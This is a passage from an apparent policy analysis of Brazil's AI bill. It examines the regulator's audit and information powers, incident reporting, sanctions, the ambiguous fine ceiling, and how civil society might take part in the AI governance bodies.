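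The drafting makes this worse than it needs to be. Under article 8, regulators only have to take the CBIA's guidelines "into account" when they inspect and punish, but under article 9 they must "observe" the guidelines when they waive duties. Using "into account" in both articles would help, as would banning appeals to ministers and preventing CBIA guidelines from reducing the duties of public bodies. These changes would still let an elected government set AI policy, and they should not conflict with the limit on spending amendments.

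## Audits, sanctions and civil-society participation

Even an authority with enough staff and directors who are secure in their posts has to learn that a system is doing harm, get the evidence and impose a penalty big enough to matter to a large company. For example, a job applicant might suspect that the software a recruitment company uses to rank candidates marks down people from poor neighbourhoods. The Senate's text treats applicant screening as high-risk, and the ANPD would handle the case if no sectoral regulator claimed it.

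### How a case starts

The applicant could complain to the ANPD. Under article 46 in Gomes's text of 3 December 2024, the agency also takes anonymous complaints and must have ways to protect complainants' identities. This probably matters most for employees, such as an engineer who may know which variables the model uses when the applicant sees only the rejection. The coalition did not request these protections in its 2023 chapter on the authority, so the bill goes further than CDR did on this point.

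Under Article 42, the company may also have to report serious security incidents, including danger to life, failures of critical infrastructure and serious violations of fundamental rights. The regulator checks how serious the incident is and can order the company to reverse or limit the damage.

In the coalition's note, Azevedo and colleagues asked for rules on reporting incidents that seriously affect rights such as privacy and freedom of expression. They got nearly what they asked for, as the ANPD would issue binding rules on how to report serious incidents, "notably" those that affect fundamental rights. Senator Marcos Rogério tried to remove violations of rights from article 42 because he found the wording ambiguous, but Gomes refused.

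The duty could be slow to start, though, because companies don't have to report anything until the regulator has set a deadline and criteria for severity, and article 42 sets no date for that. The duty also fits the recruitment case badly, because software that ranks people exactly as its makers intended has not had an "incident" in the usual sense. Under article 25, which fits better, a company that discovers an unexpected and significant risk to people's rights after launch must tell the regulator immediately and, where necessary, the people affected.

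### What inspectors could see

The company will probably argue first that its ranking model is a trade secret. Azevedo and colleagues wanted the authority to be able to audit a system regardless of trade secrets whenever it had well-founded grounds to believe that the system might break the law, and to order companies to hand over information during a case. The authority would have to protect the secrets and would be held responsible for any failure to do so.

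Article 49 lets the ANPD carry out or order an audit when it needs one to check compliance. This test is easier to meet than the coalition's because the agency would not need to suspect a breach. However, the power covers fewer systems because it is limited to those that are high-risk or "produce relevant legal effects". The second category could still be useful because it might include a bank's credit model that nobody has classified as high-risk.

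The article guarantees that trade secrets will be treated confidentially. This makes sense only if inspectors get to see them, so the better reading is that secrecy does not block an audit. But this is not explicit in the text, and a company could spend months arguing the opposite in court. The coalition's wording would remove that argument.

The power to compel information is less complete. The ANPD can demand details from public bodies that use AI, and developers of generative AI must produce evidence of their safety measures if an SIA member requests it during a case. Article 49 has no equivalent clause for a private recruitment company. The ANPD could probably get the documents through an audit or its full inspection powers as residual regulator, but adding a sentence along the lines the coalition suggests would be safer.

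Inspectors may also find fewer documents than they would have under the original bill. Article 13 of *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) required every provider to assess its system's risk before launch and to keep a record even if it concluded that the risk was not high. A fraudulent or incomplete assessment could lead to penalties. Gomes made the assessment a good practice rather than a requirement, except for generative AI, according to *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, a set of slides from the Câmara dos Deputados on the Senate's text.

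A high-risk system still needs a full impact assessment. But a recruitment company that skipped the first step could say it never realised its system was high-risk, and the ANPD would have no earlier record to check that claim against.

This is hard to reconcile with the coalition's own understanding of the bill. At a Senate human rights hearing on 3 December 2024, the coalition's representative, Paula Guedes, described a system in which companies first assess themselves and the authority checks them afterwards (Senado Federal, *Ata da 51ª Reunião, Extraordinária, da Comissão de Direitos Humanos*, 2024). Such checks depend on what companies have written down.

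Companies have a legitimate worry about secrecy, but it is not a good reason to stop an audit. A ranking model may be a recruitment firm's main asset, and nobody can undo a leak to a competitor. The Senate's text holds the ANPD and any outside auditors to security and confidentiality requirements, but article 49 sets no specific penalty for a leak. Under article 37 of the Constitution, public bodies are already liable for damage their staff cause, so a company could sue over a leak from the ANPD. It is less clear who would pay if the leak came from an outside auditor, and the bill should settle that.

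### The penalties

The ANPD can order preventive measures before a case ends, including a coercive fine to make the company comply. This fine is subject to the same overall limit as the final fine. The agency can also use preventive measures if it fears the company could make the final decision ineffective. A settlement, in which the company commits to fixing the problem, could also end the case.

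Otherwise, article 50 provides for six penalties:

- a warning
- a fine
- publication of the infringement, once the authority has confirmed it
- exclusion from sandboxes, or limits on taking part, for up to five years
- partial or total suspension of the system's development, supply or operation, either temporary or permanent
- a ban on processing certain databases.

The authority can combine sanctions. It must weigh factors such as the gravity of the breach, the company's good faith and its cooperation. Joining a voluntary code of practice can count as a sign of good faith, which gives companies a reason to join but could also make membership an easy way to reduce future penalties.

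The rules are stricter for systems that the law bans. The authority must at least fine the offender and, if the offender is a legal entity, suspend some or all of its activities. The suspension could therefore affect much more than the banned system.

Public bodies can receive every penalty except a fine. This is defensible, since fining a ministry mostly moves public money around, but it conflicts with the rule on banned systems. The Chamber's slides give ranking people for access to public policies as an example of a banned use. If a city government did this, one paragraph of article 50 would require a fine and another would prohibit one. Suspension would then be the main penalty, as it would for police technology, where the bill is already unclear about who the regulator is.

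The coalition has said little about sanctions. Its 2023 chapter on the authority does not discuss them, and its 2025 briefings do not address the bill's enforcement chapter. At the December 2024 hearing, Guedes said that the oversight arrangement gives the law "teeth", but in that passage she did not discuss the size of fines or the types of penalty. CDR does not appear to have taken a public position on exempting public bodies from fines, which is surprising given its concern about police use of AI.

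A penalty would not compensate the rejected applicant, who would have to sue. Article 37 of the bill would help by requiring the judge to reverse the burden of proof when the victim is at a disadvantage or the system's workings make proof too difficult. Azevedo and colleagues criticised PL 21/2020 for leaving victims to prove the company's fault.

### How large the fine could be

The 3 December text limits the fine "in total" to R$50 million per infringement and then adds, for private companies, "or up to 2%" of the group's gross turnover in Brazil in its last financial year, excluding taxes. The ceiling is usually summarized as R$50 million per infringement or 2% of turnover, but the sentence in the text that joins the two figures is faulty.

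The data protection law is clearer about fines. As STG News quotes it, a fine can reach 2% of turnover, limited to R$50 million in total per infringement. The AI bill would work in much the same way without the "or", but read literally, that word could make the two figures alternatives and let the authority use the larger one.

For two companies of different size, the maximum fine for one infringement would be:

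| Group turnover in Brazil | 2% of turnover | If R$50 million caps every fine | If the larger figure applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| R$100 million | R$2 million | R$2 million | R$50 million |
| R$10 billion | R$200 million | R$50 million | R$200 million |

On the first reading, the R$50 million cap lowers the maximum fine only for companies with turnover above R$2.5 billion, the point at which 2% of turnover equals the cap. A company with turnover of R$10 billion therefore risks at most 0.5% of it, rather than 2%.

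The second reading would allow larger fines on large companies, but it would also let the authority fine the smaller company half its annual turnover for a single infringement. The first reading is more likely to be right because it fits the words "in total", matches the existing law and avoids that result. But R$150 million is enough money to litigate over, so Congress should clarify the sentence before it becomes law.

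The 2% applies only to turnover in Brazil. On the first reading, a foreign developer with R$50 million in Brazilian sales would face a maximum fine of R$1 million, however much it earned elsewhere. Losing the right to operate the system in Brazil could be a much bigger threat to such a company than the fine.

The penalty also depends on what counts as one infringement, which article 50 does not settle. If the recruitment software unfairly rejected 10,000 people, the company might have committed one infringement or 10,000. The ANPD would have to publish a method for calculating penalties, after a public consultation and a regulatory impact analysis. The data protection law had a similar requirement, which the agency had to meet before it could issue fines. The first AI fines could therefore come well after the law takes effect.

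Companies have also objected, through sympathetic senators, to being fined twice. Penalties under the AI law would not replace those under the consumer code or the data protection law. If the larger company in the table also broke the data protection law with the same model, its combined maximum fine would be R$100 million even on the first reading.

Mecias de Jesus's *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)* would have allowed AI penalties only where no other law already punished the conduct, and left them to sectoral regulators. Esperidião Amin's amendment of the same title was narrower and would have banned adding AI penalties to those for data protection and consumer offences. Gomes rejected Jesus's amendment. Amin's appears to be one of his plenary amendments. According to the Senado Federal's record, he withdrew some of those and the Senate rejected the rest.

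The objection is partly right. The two laws protect different things, so separate penalties can be fair, but the total should be related to the harm. Article 50 requires the authority to consider earlier penalties for the same act, but only if they are final, so two authorities working at the same time could each ignore the other's case. Counting pending cases as well would solve most of the problem without the broad exemption that Jesus wanted.

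### Outside experts in audits

Civil society could take part at three points: during an audit, before the authority makes a rule, and through a permanent seat in the SIA. The coalition's 2023 note is most specific about audits. Azevedo and colleagues wanted specialists from universities, research centres and civil-society organisations to take part in them and have access to information about how systems work. The authority would accredit these specialists for particular cases and set limits on what they could do.

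The Senate's text largely provides for this. The ANPD may accredit institutions to access data for audits and research, under criteria that it must first put to public consultation. The article does not mention civil society, so those criteria would determine whether digital rights groups could qualify or only universities. A wide choice of institutions would be useful to an agency short of AI specialists.

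Article 34 lets regulators accredit outside bodies to check whether companies follow the governance rules. These conformity assessment bodies could well be commercial firms. The ANPD must keep a public register of them, and they face continuous monitoring and periodic reassessment. Article 49 has no such provisions for the institutions that help with audits, though the ANPD could add them by regulation.

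Giving outsiders access strengthens the trade-secret objection, because each additional person could leak information. The coalition's case-by-case accreditation would be safer for companies than a standing licence to see data, and the ANPD could write it into the criteria. The ANPD should also require auditors to declare their interests. A laboratory funded by a competitor of the recruitment company should not inspect the company's model, and an organisation suing the company probably should not either.

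### Consultations and hearings

The coalition also wanted the authority to hold consultations and hearings before adopting or changing rules of general interest. The original bill required both, along with a regulatory impact analysis, before the authority could update the risk lists. The later text requires consultation on specific matters, such as the method for setting penalties, but articles 46 to 49 impose no general duty to consult on rules.

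Other laws already require much of the consultation the coalition requests. The data protection law requires the ANPD to hold a consultation and a hearing before it issues regulations, and the 2019 agencies law requires agencies to consult on draft rules of general interest. The agencies law does not cover every sectoral regulator, however, and the Central Bank is one of those outside it. The coalition's request would therefore add most if Congress applied it to every member of the SIA that writes AI rules.

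Consultation takes time, and delaying a rule by a year can leave people unprotected for that year. The delay affects general rules more than urgent cases, because the ANPD could still order the recruitment company to stop using its software without consulting the public first. For rules that cannot wait, Congress could allow a temporary rule with a consultation afterwards.

A consultation can also meet the legal requirement but achieve very little. In October 2023 the coalition complained to senators that their AI committee had announced a hearing only in the week it took place, without explaining how it chose the speakers. Companies with lawyers in Brasília can respond at a few days' notice, but a community group in Rondônia probably can't. Guedes told senators in 2024 that the people a system will affect should take part, partly because they may not need the technology at all. A consultation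 that gave these people long notice and made some effort to reach them would serve that aim better than a form on a government website.

### Seats in the SIA

Ação Educativa's *A Importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (August 2024) contains the clearest demand for permanent seats. The signatories wanted the bill to explicitly include civil-society organisations in both the SIA and CRIA, the cooperation council. They argued that the SIA could not write binding rules on matters such as impact assessments without organisations independent of the other interests involved. They also wanted CECIA, the expert committee, to include specialists from the humanities, social sciences and arts.

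Thirty-six organisations and a number of individuals signed the document. The organisations include Ação Educativa itself, Oxfam Brasil, the communication rights group Intervozes, and Black, LGBT and agroecology organisations. Coalizão Direitos na Rede is not on the list. Guedes signed as an individual and gave her university as her affiliation. The document is good evidence of what part of Brazilian civil society wanted, but it does not establish the coalition's position.

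CDR's own statement on the subject is much vaguer. In the 2023 note, Azevedo and colleagues said the bill should copy measures in the data protection law that broaden participation in the regulator. They presumably meant the National Council for Data Protection, a 23-member advisory body. It has three seats for civil-society organisations, three for employers' confederations, and others for government, researchers, workers and other groups.

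Senator Laércio Oliveira asked for only the employers' part of that arrangement in Amendment 150, filed in November 2024. He wanted three seats for business confederations, to bring in their knowledge of production and the market. Gomes rejected the seats on the grounds that the SIA coordinates public bodies, which also counts against the first demand in Ação Educativa's document. His reason is hard to reconcile with article 68 of his own text, under which governments at every level are to set up AI governance with business, civil society and academics.

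The Senate's text reserves no seats for civil society. The government's bill, PL 6237/2025, is only somewhat more explicit. It would add two committees of experts and civil-society representatives to the SIA, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil* (2025).

| Body | Bill | Place for civil society | Power over binding decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIA | PL 2338/2023 | Takes part in the forum; no fixed seats | None; it issues guidelines and suggestions |
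| CECIA | PL 2338/2023 | No reserved seats | None; it gives technical guidance |
| CBIA | PL 6237/2025 | None; ministers and the head of the ANPD only | Its guidelines constrain regulators |
| Two new committees | PL 6237/2025 | Seats, but the number is unclear | Their advice does not bind the CBIA |

It is unclear whether members of the two committees would vote among themselves. Neither bill gives civil society a vote on rules or penalties.

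That is probably right for penalties. If business groups and campaigners could vote in the recruitment case, the company might be judged by its competitors or declared opponents. The coalition's own argument for independence also supports this.

Advisory seats carry less risk, but their holders can still dominate the debate. The executive would choose the members of CRIA and CECIA, so a government could appoint friendly organisations and claim it had consulted civil society. A few large organisations from São Paulo and Brasília could also keep the seats for years. Both outcomes would be less likely if each sector elected its own representatives for fixed terms, reappointment were limited, and representatives had to disclose their funding publicly.
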